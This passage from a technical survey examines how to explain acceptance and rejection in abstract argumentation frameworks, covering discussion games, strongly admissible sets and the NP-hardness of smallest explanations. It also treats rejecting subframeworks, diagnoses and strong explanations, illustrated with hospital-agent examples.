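In the tree, each attacker of x0 starts its own branch, and each branch needs its own copy of x1. Each copy of x1 has two attackers, so the next level has four branches, and the number doubles with every level after that. After ten levels there are 2^10 = 1,024 branches, each ending with a copy of x10. A framework with twenty levels would have only 61 arguments, but its tree would have more than a million branches.

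Caminada's *Strong Admissibility Revisited* compares discussion games for grounded semantics and finds large differences in efficiency. An older, tree-based game can need a number of moves exponential in the size of the labelling it builds. *A Discussion Game for Grounded Semantics*, also by Caminada, describes a game that avoids this by never arguing the same point twice.

For e, the new game takes ten moves. The proponent claims that e must be accepted, and the opponent objects that d cannot be ruled out. The proponent then claims c, the opponent raises b, and the proponent claims a. Since a has no attackers, the opponent concedes a, withdraws b, concedes c, withdraws d and concedes e. Each of the five arguments comes up twice. If the proponent plays well, the number of moves is always twice the size of the resulting labelling.

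In the ten-level framework, once the opponent concedes x10, both attackers of x9 are defeated and the players never have to argue for x10 again. The table compares the sizes of the different explanations for e and x0. Each size includes the explained argument if it belongs to the set.

| Explanation | Hospital, five arguments | Ten levels, 31 arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Root reason | 1 | 1 |
| Necessary arguments | 3 | 11 |
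| Smallest sufficient set | 3 | 11 |
| Whole grounded extension | 3 | 11 |
| Labelling | 5 | 31 |
| Moves in Caminada's game | 10 | 62 |
| Nodes in the dispute tree | 5 | 4,093 |

The tree is so large because it repeats arguments, not because the reasoning is complicated. The repetition has an advantage, because it makes each branch complete in itself. Someone with a particular objection to x0 could follow the 20 arguments from that objection to x10 along a single branch and ignore the other 1,023 branches.

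### Minimal and smallest explanations

An explanation is minimal if removing any part of it means it is no longer an explanation. It is smallest if no other explanation has fewer elements. Borg and Bex show the difference with a framework of seven arguments, A to G. The argument to explain is A, and its only attacker is B. Both C and E attack B. C has one attacker, D, and attacks it back. E also has one attacker, F, but needs G to attack F.

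So C can defend A alone, while E defends A only together with G. If A itself is left out, {C} and {E, G} are both minimal explanations, but only {C} is smallest. The set {C, E, G} also defends A but is neither minimal nor smallest. A program could start from {C, E, G} and keep dropping arguments as long as the rest still defend A. It would end with {C} if it dropped E first, and with {E, G} if it dropped C first.

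The difference here is only one argument, but in other frameworks it can be arbitrarily large. If E depended on a chain of a hundred defenders instead of G alone, the set containing E and the whole chain would still be minimal. A solver that returns only minimal explanations can therefore still return very long ones.

The smallest explanation is not always the most useful, and Borg and Bex call minimality "a rather crude measure". In the police example, they first take all the defenders in each extension and count the premises behind them. The smallest explanation for fraud then has three premises: the complainant paid, the seller did not deliver, and the seller gave no contact details. Minimality excludes the explanations about fake products because they have more premises, even though selling fakes is a separate way to commit fraud.

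Applying the same size rule to sufficient sets gives a better result, because both grounds for fraud appear. The explanation about fake products no longer needs a premise about contact details, so it also has three premises. The only necessary premise for fraud is that the complainant paid. That is useful to know, but payment alone does not make a case fraud.

### Length, checkability and the reasoning shown

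A short explanation can still be hard to verify. An explanation is checkable if a program can verify it in time polynomial in the size of the framework. Admissible sets are checkable even when they are long, since a program only has to go through the attacks. Few people would read a set of 4,000 arguments, but a second, independently written program could check it quickly.

The opposite can happen with necessary arguments. In the earlier framework built from a logical formula, some admissible set contains φ exactly when the formula is satisfiable. We add arguments t, u and g, where u is the only attacker of t, and both φ and g attack u. Nothing attacks g, so {g, t} is admissible. The argument g is necessary for t exactly when φ cannot take its place, that is, when the formula is unsatisfiable.

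For the formula (x or y) and (not-x or y), the set {φ, y, t} is admissible and does not contain g. If the clause (not-y) is added, no admissible set contains φ, and g becomes necessary. The claim "g is necessary for t" concerns only one argument, but verifying claims of this kind is coNP-complete. With hundreds of variables, the reader might have to accept the claim without verifying it.

Dispute trees fail the test for a different reason, their size. Verifying a step only requires looking up one attack, but in frameworks like the ten-level one, the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of arguments.

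Explanations also differ in how much of the reasoning they show. If the son receives only the root reason, he learns that a doctor found the patient capable last week, but not what that has to do with telling his sister. The set {a, c, e} adds the patient's consent. With the labelling, he also sees that a request for privacy was overridden. Caminada describes a complete labelling as a position with reasons for everything one accepts or rejects, but to see those reasons the son also needs the attacks, which the dispute tree includes.

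Even a labelling can hide a disagreement between preferred extensions. With two doctors, the labelling based on {a, c, e} labels f out because a attacks f. But f also attacks a, and another preferred extension accepts f and rejects a. If the son read only the first labelling, he could easily and wrongly conclude that the second doctor had been refuted.

### Whether arguments are a fair unit

All these measures count an argument as one element, whatever it contains. This is reasonable in the hospital example, where each argument is a short sentence. In a value specification, one argument might be "the patient has since consented" and another a page about when a parent may overrule a teenager. An explanation with three arguments like the second could take longer to read than one with twenty like the first, and it could also be harder to understand for reasons other than length.

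Counting premises, as Borg and Bex do in the police example, partly accounts for what an argument contains. It can also change which parts of an explanation are necessary. In one of their examples, an argument from premises r and s and another from s and t support the same conclusion. Neither argument is necessary, because the other would be enough, but premise s is necessary because both use it. A list of premises would therefore be more useful than a list of arguments to someone who wanted to challenge the conclusion.

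A count of arguments can also include the same dispute several times. In *Subargument Argumentation Frameworks*, Liao (2026) considers an argument b1 that is part of b2, which is part of b3. If a attacks b1, a standard framework usually also records attacks from a on b2 and b3, since both rely on b1. A labelling that accepts a and lists everything it defeats then has three arguments out, although a directly disputes only b1. Liao points out that the attacks alone no longer show where the conflict began.

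Authors can also shorten explanations without making them easier to read. In the hospital framework, they could merge a and c into one argument: "the patient, whom a doctor found capable last week, has since consented". The explanation for e would then contain two arguments instead of three, but almost the same number of words. And if the son accepted that his parent had consented but doubted the doctor's finding, he would no longer have a separate argument to dispute.

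## Finding the smallest explanation of why an argument is accepted

A program can compute the grounded extension in polynomial time, so it can quickly tell whether an argument belongs to it. But Dvořák and Wallner (2020), in *Computing Strongly Admissible Sets*, proved that finding the shortest explanation of why an argument belongs is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. The problem is NP-hard even for frameworks without cycles in which the grounded extension takes only two rounds to compute.

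### Strongly admissible sets

To show that an argument is in the grounded extension, it is enough to give a strongly admissible set that contains it. A set is strongly admissible if, for every member x, some strongly admissible subset without x defends x. The definition is recursive, but each step uses a smaller subset, so the recursion ends at the empty set, which defends only unattacked arguments. An argument therefore cannot help to defend itself, even indirectly.

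In the five-argument hospital example, {a, c, e} is strongly admissible because the empty set defends a, {a} defends c, and {a, c} defends e. After adding the second doctor's finding, f, the set is still admissible but no longer strongly admissible, because only a attacks f, so a would have to defend itself against f.

To check a set, a program runs the grounded computation but adds only members of the set. If the computation eventually adds every member, the set is strongly admissible. Checking an explanation this way takes polynomial time.

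Caminada shows that combining two strongly admissible sets always gives another one. There is therefore a largest strongly admissible set, and it is the grounded extension. Giving someone the whole grounded extension is a correct explanation, but it is also the longest one possible. (Strong explanations, which have to hold up when other arguments are added back, are a different notion despite the name.)

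### Why the smallest set is hard to find

The proof uses set cover, an NP-hard problem. Given some elements and a collection of sets, the task is to find the fewest sets that together contain every element.

Suppose a research team asks the hospital's agent for a patient's record. Let t be the argument "send the record". Five objections, numbered 1 to 5, attack t, and six safeguards each attack the objections they answer:

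- S1 answers 1 and 2
- S2 answers 2 and 4
- S3 answers 2, 3 and 4
- S4 answers 3 and 5
- S5 answers 4
- S6 answers 5

Apart from the story, this is Dvořák and Wallner's example. The framework has 12 arguments. Nothing attacks the six safeguards, so the first round of the grounded computation accepts them all. Together they attack every objection, so the second round adds t. The grounded extension has seven members.

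An explanation of t cannot contain an objection, because every objection attacks t. It must consist of t and enough safeguards to answer all five objections. Only S1 answers objection 1, and no safeguard answers both 4 and 5, so at least three safeguards are necessary. S1, S3 and S4 are enough, so {S1, S3, S4, t} is a smallest explanation, with four members. Three other choices of safeguards give explanations of the same size.

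The same translation works for any set cover problem. A cover with k sets corresponds to a strongly admissible set with k + 1 arguments, so a fast method for finding smallest explanations would also solve set cover quickly. The number of possible combinations grows from 64 with six safeguards to more than 10^18 with 60.

These frameworks have no cycles, are bipartite, and contain no path longer than two attacks. Such restrictions make it easy to decide whether an argument is accepted, but they don't help with finding the smallest explanation, because the hard part is choosing among several good defences.

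The problem can be easy even when there is a choice of replies. If there are no cycles and each argument attacks at most one other, a program can work upwards from the unattacked arguments, computing the size of the smallest defence of each accepted argument. For each attacker, it picks the reply with the smallest defence. It then adds up the sizes of those defences, plus one for the argument itself. This method fails when one argument answers several objections, because the sum counts that argument more than once. In the earlier ten-level framework, the sum for x0 would be 2,047, although the explanation has only 11 members.

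A value specification would probably have both features. A general principle such as consent might answer many objections, and many objections might have more than one answer.

### Satisfiability without conflicting values

Dvořák and Wallner give a second proof that modifies the earlier translation from satisfiability. For the same formula, (x or y) and (not-x or y), the arguments for the values, such as x and not-x, no longer attack each other, so nothing attacks them. Two new arguments, dx and dy, attack φ. Only x and not-x attack dx, and only y and not-y attack dy.

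φ is now in the grounded extension whether or not the formula is satisfiable, because the extension simply includes both values of every variable. But an explanation with only three arguments has room for just one value of each variable besides φ. Such an explanation exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable, and here {x, y, φ} is one. Adding the clause (not-y) makes the formula unsatisfiable, and the smallest explanation grows to four arguments, for example {x, y, not-y, φ}. Deciding whether φ stands has become trivial, and all the difficulty of satisfiability has moved into the limit on size.

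### No guarantee of coming close

Dvořák and Wallner show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always find a strongly admissible set within a constant factor c of the smallest size, however large c is. This includes a factor of two, even though an explanation twice as long as necessary would still be useful to most readers.

They rely on a theorem by Irit Dinur and David Steurer about set cover with n elements. For every ε > 0, finding a cover within a factor of (1 − ε) ln n of the smallest is NP-hard. This factor grows slowly with n, but for any fixed ε < 1 it eventually exceeds any constant.

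Suppose a fast method always found an explanation at most c times as large as the smallest one. If the smallest cover has k sets, the smallest explanation has k + 1 arguments, so the method returns at most c(k + 1) arguments. Removing t leaves a cover with at most c(k + 1) − 1 sets, which is at most 2ck because k is at least 1. For c = 3, the method would find covers at most 6 times as large as the smallest. But ln n exceeds 6 above about 400 elements, so on sufficiently large instances the method would achieve a better factor than the theorem allows.

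The standard greedy method for set cover gives a weaker guarantee. It repeatedly takes the set that covers the most remaining elements, and it never uses more than about ln n + 1 times the minimum number of sets, where n is the number of elements to cover. With 1,000 objections, that is a factor of about eight. This guarantee applies only to frameworks shaped like the safeguards example. In deeper frameworks, a safeguard that answers many objections may need a long defence of its own, which the greedy method does not count.

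The result about constant factors concerns only the worst case and leaves open how well a fast method does on ordinary frameworks.

### Counting defeated arguments as well

The size of a labelling includes the defeated arguments, and it determines the length of Caminada's discussion game. Caminada and Dunne (2020) prove in *Minimal Strong Admissibility* that deciding whether an argument has a strongly admissible labelling of size at most k is NP-complete, again even when the framework has no cycles.

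In the safeguards example, every explanation has to defeat all five objections, so the smallest labelling has nine elements, compared with 12 for the grounded extension. With n objections, every labelling that accepts t has at least n + 2 elements, and one with no unnecessary safeguard has at most 2n + 1. So in frameworks of this shape, it is easy to find a labelling within a factor of two of the smallest, but it is not easy to do the same for the smallest set.

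That advantage disappears if each safeguard has n objections of its own, all answered by one further argument. Every additional safeguard then adds n + 1 elements to the labelling, so using too many safeguards again makes it much larger. Dvořák and Wallner note that their hardness results extend to counting attackers or a weighted combination of attackers and members.

Caminada and Dunne also study the problem of checking that a given labelling is the smallest, which is coNP-complete. They turn a formula with n variables and 4n − 1 clauses into a framework with two ways to defend an argument θ. One always works and gives a labelling with 6n + 3 elements, while the other gives 6n + 2 but works only if the formula is satisfiable. With 100 variables, the framework has 1,103 arguments, and confirming that a labelling of size 603 is the smallest means showing that the formula is unsatisfiable.

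The result limits what an auditor can verify, even though reading 603 elements instead of 602 makes little difference to a reader. An auditor can quickly check that an explanation is correct, but may have to trust a claim that no shorter one exists.

### Building up and pruning down

In *Tractable Algorithms for Strong Admissibility*, Caminada and Harikrishnan (2024) give up the guarantee of finding the smallest labelling in order to run faster. Their method first builds a labelling upwards from the unattacked arguments, then prunes it downwards from the argument being explained.

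The method depends on a min-max numbering, which records how far each argument is from the unattacked ones:

- An accepted argument gets 1 plus the highest number among its attackers, or simply 1 if it has none.
- A defeated argument gets 1 plus the lowest number among its accepted attackers.

In the five-argument hospital example, a gets 1, b gets 2, c gets 3, d gets 4 and e gets 5. With the second doctor, a and f attack each other, so in the labelling based on {a, c, e} each would need a larger number than the other, and both numbers are infinite by definition. An admissible labelling is strongly admissible exactly when all its numbers are finite.

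A small framework, simplified from one of Caminada and Harikrishnan's examples, shows both steps. A attacks B, B attacks C, C and D both attack E, and E attacks F. The task is to explain why F is accepted.

The building step begins by accepting A and D, which have no attackers, and puts them in a queue. It takes A from the front, labels B out with number 2, and accepts C with number 3, because C has no other attackers. It puts C at the back of the queue. It then takes D, labels E out with number 2, and accepts F with number 3. Building stops because F is now accepted. The labelling has six elements, with A, C, D and F in and B and E out.

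If the program took C from the queue before D, the labelling would still be correct, but E and F would get the wrong numbers, 4 and 5 respectively.

Pruning starts again from F. It keeps F's attacker, E, and then the accepted attacker of E with the lowest number, D. Since D has no attackers, pruning stops there, without keeping A, B or C. The final labelling has three elements, with D and F in and E out.

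Always taking the lowest number prevents circular defences. Each attacker of an accepted argument has a lower number than that argument, and the reply selected during pruning has a lower number still, so every chain of attacks and replies ends at an unattacked argument. Caminada and Harikrishnan prove that the result is always strongly admissible and that the method takes at most on the order of n³ steps.

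However, a low number only means that the chain of replies is short, and the defence can still need many arguments. In one of their counterexamples, A's only attacker is B, and either C or H can answer B. Defending C takes a single chain with two more accepted arguments. H has three attackers, and each needs a separate unattacked reply. H gets the number 3 and C gets 5, so the method selects H and returns a labelling with nine elements, although the smallest has seven. If H had a hundred attackers, the method would return 203 elements and the smallest labelling would still have seven.

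This framework has no cycles, and each argument attacks at most one other, so summing the replies that enlarge the labelling least would find the smallest labelling. The problem is easy here, but the method still fails because of its selection rule.

In the safeguards example, all six safeguards have the number 1, so the numbers can't help the program choose between them. If the program handles the objections in the order 1 to 5, it always ends with three safeguards. In the order 4, 5, 2, 1, 3, it could select S5, S6, S2, S1 and S4, although S1, S4 and S5 would be enough. The output can therefore contain unnecessary arguments.

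A further pass would remove the unnecessary arguments. The program leaves out each argument in turn, reruns the grounded computation on the remaining set, and drops the argument if t is still accepted. This takes polynomial time and always produces a minimal explanation, though not necessarily a smallest one. I would add this pass to any system that shows explanations to people, although on competition frameworks the original method usually finds a smallest labelling without it.

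### Searching for an exact answer

Dvořák and Wallner also wrote two programs that find a smallest set. One uses answer set programming, in which the programmer writes logical rules and a general solver searches for solutions. Their rules pick a candidate set, run the grounded computation inside it, and reject the set if the computation misses any member. The solver looks for a smallest set that passes this test and contains the queried argument.

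The other program uses integer linear programming, which minimises a sum subject to linear inequalities over whole numbers. It needs a variable for each argument in each round of the computation, so the number of variables can grow with the square of the number of arguments. To reduce that number, the program first discards every argument that has no chain of attacks leading to the queried one. It then computes the grounded extension and keeps only its members and their attackers. This excludes no solutions, because every strongly admissible set lies inside the grounded extension.

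That preparation could help a great deal with a large value specification. If only 40 accepted arguments are relevant to a decision, the computationally demanding search involves just those 40 and their attackers, even if the specification contains many thousands of arguments.

### Arguments outside the grounded extension

When the two doctors disagree, the grounded extension is empty, so no strongly admissible set can explain why e is accepted. The explanation has to be an ordinary admissible set, and deciding whether any admissible set contains e is NP-complete.

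Checking whether an admissible set containing e is minimal takes only polynomial time. For each member other than e, the program leaves that member out and finds the largest admissible subset of the rest by repeatedly removing undefended arguments, as in a bipartite framework. The original set is minimal if and only if none of these subsets contains e, because any smaller admissible set containing e would have to lack at least one of the other members.

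In the six-argument case, the set {a, c, e} is minimal. Without a, nothing in the set attacks b, so c is undefended and must be removed. Nothing then attacks d, so e must be removed too. Without c, a can still defend itself by attacking f, but e has no defence against d. The set {b, e, f} is also minimal.

The same test can shrink any admissible set to a minimal one, which may still be much larger than the smallest. Finding the smallest is harder, even when the solver starts with an admissible set. In a framework without cycles, every admissible set is strongly admissible, so the safeguards example and the result about constant factors apply to admissible sets too.

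Caminada, Dvořák and Vesic (2016), in *Preferred Semantics as Socratic Discussion*, measure an admissible set by how many attackers it has. In their discussion game, one player defends a position and the other asks about each of its attackers. For a set with the fewest possible attackers, the discussion takes twice that number of moves, plus one. In the example with two doctors, {a, c, e} has three attackers and {b, e, f} has two, so the shortest discussion about e takes five moves and relies on the second doctor. Checking that a given set has the fewest attackers is coNP-complete.

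## Explaining rejection, and explanations that hold when arguments are added back

The set {a, c, e} explains why the hospital's agent told the daughter the test result, and anyone can check it by going through the attacks. Suppose the patient asks why the old request for privacy, d, was rejected. Rejection here means no admissible set contains d, so the agent has no such set to show.

The ICCMA competition rules reflect this difference. Solvers don't have to give evidence when they answer "no" to a credulous question or "yes" to a sceptical one. A "no" to a sceptical question must come with a set that shows it, such as an extension that omits the argument.

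### Proving that no defence exists

SAT solvers face the same problem when a formula is unsatisfiable, and the rules of their competition are stricter. A solver that reports "unsatisfiable" has to log a proof, and the instance counts as unsolved if the proof checker runs out of time (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, 2025). SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* mentions a few proofs from 2014 that exceeded 100 gigabytes.

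In *Smallest Explanations and Diagnoses of Rejection in Abstract Argumentation*, Niskanen and Järvisalo point out that a proof of rejection can be exponentially large, and even then gives little idea of the reasons for the rejection.

The difference in length can be seen in a game that Dunne and Bench-Capon (2001) study in *Two Party Immediate Response Disputes*. A challenger attacks an argument and a defender answers each attack. When a line of attack fails, the challenger can go back and try another. A defender who gets stuck withdraws everything except the original argument and starts again, but may not rebuild a combination that has already failed.

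If the argument is acceptable, the shortest dispute takes two moves for each other argument in the smallest admissible set containing it. For e, the other arguments are c and a, so four moves are enough. In the framework for (x or y) and (not-x or y), φ needs only y, so the dispute ends after two moves. The challenger plays c1 and the defender plays y, which also attacks c2.

Adding the clause (not-y) makes the formula unsatisfiable, and the challenger can now win, but it takes longer:

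1. The challenger plays c3, and the defender gives the only answer, not-y. The challenger plays c1, and the defender answers with x. The challenger then plays c2. Its attackers are not-x and y, which conflict with x and not-y, so the defender has to withdraw.
2. The challenger plays c3 again, and the defender answers with not-y. The challenger plays c1. The defender may not combine x with not-y a second time, and so withdraws again.
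3. The challenger plays c3. The defender has now learned that not-y always fails, and has no other answer.

That is 11 moves, counting the two withdrawals, but larger formulas can require far more. Dunne and Bench-Capon show how to turn any successful rebuttal of φ into a logical proof of about the same length, in a proof system without the "cut" rule. Roughly, cut lets a proof establish a lemma once and reuse it wherever it helps. The logician Alasdair Urquhart had already found formulas whose proofs are exponentially long without cut but only polynomially long with it. The corresponding disputes therefore need exponentially many moves, however well the challenger plays.

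Better rules might shorten those particular disputes. But as Saribatur and colleagues note, rejection is coNP-complete, so under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, no kind of witness for rejection can always have polynomial size.

### Rejecting subframeworks

Saribatur and colleagues look instead for a small part of the framework that is enough to cause the rejection. Let A be the framework's set of arguments and S a subset of A. The subframework for S consists of the arguments in S and the attacks among them. It is a rejecting subframework for x if, for every set S′ with S ⊆ S′ ⊆ A, x is not credulously accepted in the subframework for S′. This means x remains rejected whichever of the other arguments are added back.

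In the hospital example, {c} is enough to reject d. Only b attacks c, so any defence of d against c would have to use b. But b also attacks d, so no admissible set can contain both b and d. The answer to the patient can therefore be one line, "you have since consented", and nobody has to settle whether the patient has capacity.

The set {b} is not enough, although b also attacks d. With only b and d present, d fails. If a is added back without c, d succeeds, because a attacks b and {a, d} is admissible. If c is then added, d fails again. The definition covers every larger part because adding arguments can change the result in either direction. If the agent blamed the patient's lack of capacity, the patient could reply that a doctor found otherwise last week, and the agent could not answer that using b alone.

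The short answer works only because b attacks both c and d. If b were instead "the patient lacked capacity when consenting", it would attack the consent (c) but not the earlier request (d). The attacks among the first four arguments would then form a chain from a to b to c to d, which is Saribatur and colleagues' opening example. Adding b back without a would defend d, so the smallest rejecting subframework would be {a, c}.

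Saribatur and colleagues also prove that any strongly admissible set that attacks an argument forms a rejecting subframework for it. In the original hospital example, {a, c} is such a set for d. So whenever a member of the grounded extension attacks the rejected argument, a program can use the polynomial-time methods for strong admissibility to explain the rejection by showing why the attacker is accepted. The explanation may be longer than necessary, as in this example, because it includes the attacker's whole defence.

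Some rejections have no such explanation. The next example takes its attacks from one of Saribatur and colleagues' frameworks and adds a story about whether to send a patient home tonight.

- g: "send the patient home tonight"
- o1: "somebody has to stay with the patient"
- o2: "somebody has to fetch medicine from across town"
- r1: "the daughter can stay with the patient"
- r2: "the daughter can fetch the medicine"
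- p: "the daughter will be out all evening"
- q: "the daughter will be at home all evening"

Both o1 and o2 attack g. The reply r1 attacks o1, and r2 attacks o2. Argument p attacks r1, q attacks r2, and p and q attack each other. Every argument has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty.

No admissible set contains g. Such a set would need both replies, r1 and r2, but defending r1 against p requires q, and q attacks r2 because the daughter cannot be in two places at once. There are two minimal rejecting subframeworks, {o1, o2, p} and {o1, o2, q}. Neither is an admissible set. In the first, nothing attacks r2, which attacks o2. The two objections alone are not enough to reject g, because both replies could be added back without p or q, and g would then be accepted.

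Whether there is a rejection to explain also depends on the semantics. When the second doctor's finding, f, joins the original hospital example, e is still credulously accepted under admissible semantics, so there is no rejection to explain. Under grounded semantics, e is not accepted and the agent stays silent. The only minimal rejecting subframework for e then consists of the privacy request (a), the claim of incapacity (b) and the two conflicting medical opinions (d and f). Removing any one of these from the whole framework would put e in the grounded extension. The consent, c, is not part of the explanation because the doctors' disagreement would block e with or without it.

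### Whether the added-back parts make sense

Saribatur and colleagues acknowledge that arguments cannot always be added back freely. When a program builds arguments from a set of rules, one argument may be part of another, so the larger one cannot be present without the smaller. The definition then considers some combinations of arguments that could never occur.

A system can exclude those combinations. The rejection then has to hold in fewer of the larger parts, so every set that qualified before still qualifies, and some smaller sets may also qualify. In the discharge example, if the writers decided that either p or q must always be present, {o1, o2} would be enough to reject g. The length of the shortest explanation therefore depends partly on which combinations of arguments the writers treat as possible.

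Another version keeps all the arguments and removes attacks. An explanation is then a set of attacks that keeps x rejected whichever other attacks are restored. For d in the hospital example, the attack from c on d is no longer enough, because restoring the attack from b on c without the one from b on d would let b defend d. The two minimal explanations each combine the attack from c on d with one other attack, either the one from b on d or the one from a on b.

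These explanations are longer than {c}, but they show more of the reasoning. In both, consent cancels the request. The first adds that a lack of capacity would cancel it too, and the second adds that the doctor's finding removes the doubt about capacity.

### Smallest explanations and unsatisfiable clauses

Checking that S is a rejecting subframework means covering every larger part of the framework that contains S, and the number of these parts is exponential in the number of missing arguments. Saribatur and colleagues show that a single search covers them all, provided x does not attack itself. The search looks for a conflict-free set that contains x and attacks every argument in S that attacks it. Adding such a set to S gives a part of the framework that accepts x. With x = d, the search finds {a, d} for S = {b} but finds no such set for S = {c}, so {c} is a rejecting subframework.

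A successful search refutes the explanation, and a correct explanation means that the search has to fail. Verification is accordingly coNP-complete.

Deciding whether a rejecting subframework with at most k arguments exists is harder. A candidate set serves as the witness, but checking it requires an oracle, as with the shaded Sudoku, so the problem is in Σ₂ᵖ. Saribatur and colleagues suspected that it was also Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and Niskanen and Järvisalo proved this for admissible and stable semantics.

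The proof uses the standard translation from formulas to frameworks. A set of a formula's clauses is minimally unsatisfiable if no assignment satisfies all of them but dropping any one makes the rest satisfiable. In the translated framework, the clause arguments of such a set are exactly the arguments of a minimal rejecting subframework for φ, and the smallest such sets correspond to the smallest rejecting subframeworks.

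The formula (x or y), (not-x or y), (not-y) needs all three clauses:

- Without (not-y), setting y to true satisfies the rest.
- Without (not-x or y), setting x to true and y to false does.
- Without (x or y), setting both to false does.

So {c1, c2, c3} is the smallest explanation of why φ fails. It leaves out x, not-x, y and not-y because each can help φ only by attacking a clause argument. Whichever of them we add back, they cannot jointly counter all three clauses.

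If the formula had another thousand clauses about other variables, the same three clause arguments would still be enough. But a short explanation does not always exist. Take the clauses (x1), (not-x1 or x2), (not-x2 or x3) and so on up to (not-x100). The first clause makes x1 true, the clauses after it make x2 through x100 true in turn, and the last requires x100 to be false. Removing any one of these 101 clauses makes the formula satisfiable, so the smallest rejecting subframework for φ has 101 arguments.

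Trying to remove each argument in turn, as with admissible sets, also shrinks a rejecting subframework to a minimal one, though not necessarily to a smallest one. One pass is enough because any set that contains a rejecting subframework is also a rejecting subframework. Each step takes one coNP check, which a SAT solver can often do quickly. Verifying that an explanation is minimal is DP-complete, since it requires checking that the set is a rejecting subframework and that it stops being one if any single argument is removed.

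Niskanen and Järvisalo also translate in the other direction, so that programs that find smallest unsatisfiable sets can explain rejections in any framework. Each argument gets two variables, one for whether it is present and one for whether it belongs to the admissible set. Fixed conditions require this set to be admissible and to contain the queried argument. The program looks for the fewest statements of the form "this argument is present" that make these conditions impossible to meet.

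### Diagnoses

A patient might care less about why the request failed than about what would have to change for it to be accepted. A diagnosis gives such a change as a set of arguments or attacks whose removal makes the rejected argument acceptable. For d, {c} is a diagnosis, because {a, d} is admissible without the consent argument c. In this case, c alone also explains the rejection.

*If Nothing Is Accepted* (Baumann and Ulbricht, 2019) introduced diagnoses for frameworks in which no argument is accepted. The idea goes back to Raymond Reiter's 1987 work on finding the faulty part of a malfunctioning system. In one of the paper's examples, a traveller accepts only what every stable extension contains, and so cannot choose between Macao, Stockholm and Melbourne. *Repairing Assumption-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (Rapberger and Ulbricht, 2024) developed similar repairs for frameworks built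 from rules and assumptions. Niskanen and Järvisalo apply diagnoses to the rejection of a particular argument.

Removing attacks allows a more precise diagnosis. Deleting only the attack from c on d also makes d acceptable, since {a, c, d} then has no internal conflict and defends itself against b. Removing c means denying that the patient consented, while removing the attack means accepting the consent but denying that it cancels the earlier request. In a value specification, removing c would dispute a fact, and removing the attack would dispute a rule.

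Finding a small diagnosis is easier than finding a small rejecting subframework because removing a diagnosis makes the argument acceptable. Given the removed arguments and an admissible set containing the argument in the remaining framework, we can verify this in polynomial time. Deciding whether a diagnosis with at most k arguments exists is therefore in NP, and Niskanen and Järvisalo show that it is NP-complete. For k = 0, the problem is to decide whether the argument is already acceptable.

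In the formula example, removing any one of the three clause arguments makes φ acceptable. For any unsatisfiable formula, a smallest diagnosis corresponds to an assignment that leaves as few clauses as possible unsatisfied. Finding such an assignment is the maximum satisfiability problem, so existing solvers for it can find smallest diagnoses.

A diagnosis shows that the argument is accepted after the removal. This does not prove that the argument was rejected before, because it could have been accepted all along. Nor does it prove that a smaller removal would have failed. Verifying that a diagnosis is minimal is DP-complete, because it requires confirming that the argument stays rejected after every smaller removal.

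Diagnoses and rejecting subframeworks determine each other. A set S is a rejecting subframework exactly when it shares at least one member with every diagnosis. If S had no member in some diagnosis, adding back everything outside that diagnosis would make the argument accepted. Conversely, if the argument is accepted in some part of the framework that contains S, the arguments missing from that part form a diagnosis that does not overlap with S.

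The minimal diagnoses in the discharge example are {o1}, {o2} and {p, q}. The hospital could send the patient home if nobody had to stay, if nobody had to fetch medicine, or if nothing were known about where the daughter would be. A rejecting subframework must contain o1, o2 and at least one of p and q, so the minimal explanations are the two found earlier.

Niskanen, Mustonen and colleagues, in *Computing Smallest MUSes of Quantified Boolean Formulas*, turn this relationship into a search method. (A MUS is a minimal unsatisfiable subset.) The program collects diagnoses and repeatedly picks a smallest set that overlaps with all those found so far. On the discharge example it might go as follows:

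1. It starts with the empty set, which rejects nothing, and finds the diagnosis {p, q}.
2. It tries {p}, which is not enough, and finds the diagnosis {o1}.
3. It tries {o1, p}, which is still not enough, and finds {o2}.
4. It tries {o1, o2, p}, which rejects g.

The program can stop there. Every explanation must overlap with each of the three diagnoses, and no set of two arguments does, so the smallest explanation has three arguments. The program never has to list all the diagnoses of a large framework, though in the worst case it may need a great many.

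### Strong explanations of acceptance

The same idea of adding arguments back can shorten explanations of acceptance. Ulbricht and Wallner define a strong explanation for e as a set S of arguments such that, for every S′ with S ⊆ S′ ⊆ A, some extension of the subframework for S′ contains e.

In the five-argument hospital example, {c, e} is a strong explanation, so a is unnecessary. There are eight ways to add back some of a, b and d, and they fall into three cases:

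- If b is absent, nothing attacks c, and {c, e} is admissible.
- If b is present without a, nothing attacks b. Then {b, e} is admissible, because b attacks d.
- If a and b are both present, {a, c, e} is admissible.

Whether or not the patient has capacity, some argument defeats the old privacy request. The son can therefore be told that his parent has since consented, without any mention of the doctor. The same two arguments remain a strong explanation after the second doctor's finding is added to the framework, since {a, c, e} is still admissible. Every admissible set containing e then has at least three members and must include one of the doctors' findings.

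However, {c, e} does not show which defence applies. If b is present without a, c fails and e survives for a different reason. The son therefore could not conclude from this explanation that the consent was valid.

Every extension that contains e is also a strong explanation for e under the semantics discussed here, so the smallest strong explanation is never larger than the smallest extension containing e. Ulbricht and Wallner prove more generally that a method of explanation produces only strong explanations if it meets two conditions. An explanation's own arguments must be enough to make the conclusion acceptable, and adding further arguments from the framework to an explanation must always give another explanation.

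Because of this generality, a minimal strong explanation can contain arguments that attack each other and so cannot all be accepted together. In one of Ulbricht and Wallner's examples, some of the arguments defend the conclusion when a certain further argument is present, and others defend it when that argument is absent.

Strong explanations are also harder to verify. The table gives Ulbricht and Wallner's results for checking a given set. D₂ᵖ, the second-level counterpart of DP, combines a Σ₂ᵖ question with a Π₂ᵖ question.

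| Task | Semantics | Ordinary extension | Strong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the set an explanation? | Grounded | in P | coNP-complete |
| | Admissible, complete, stable | in P | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| | Preferred | coNP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is it also minimal? | Grounded | in P | DP-complete |
| | Admissible, stable | in P | D₂ᵖ-complete |
| | Complete, preferred | coNP-complete | D₂ᵖ-complete |

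The Π₂ᵖ entries reflect the definition, which requires that for every choice of arguments to add back, some extension contains e. Under grounded semantics, a program can quickly compute the grounded extension for each choice, so verification is hard only because there are so many choices.

In Ulbricht and Wallner's proof for the grounded case, choosing which arguments to add back amounts to choosing truth values. The proof uses the standard translation, except that the two value arguments for each variable do not attack each other and φ attacks a new argument, not-φ. The proposed explanation for not-φ contains everything except the value arguments, so only those can be added back.

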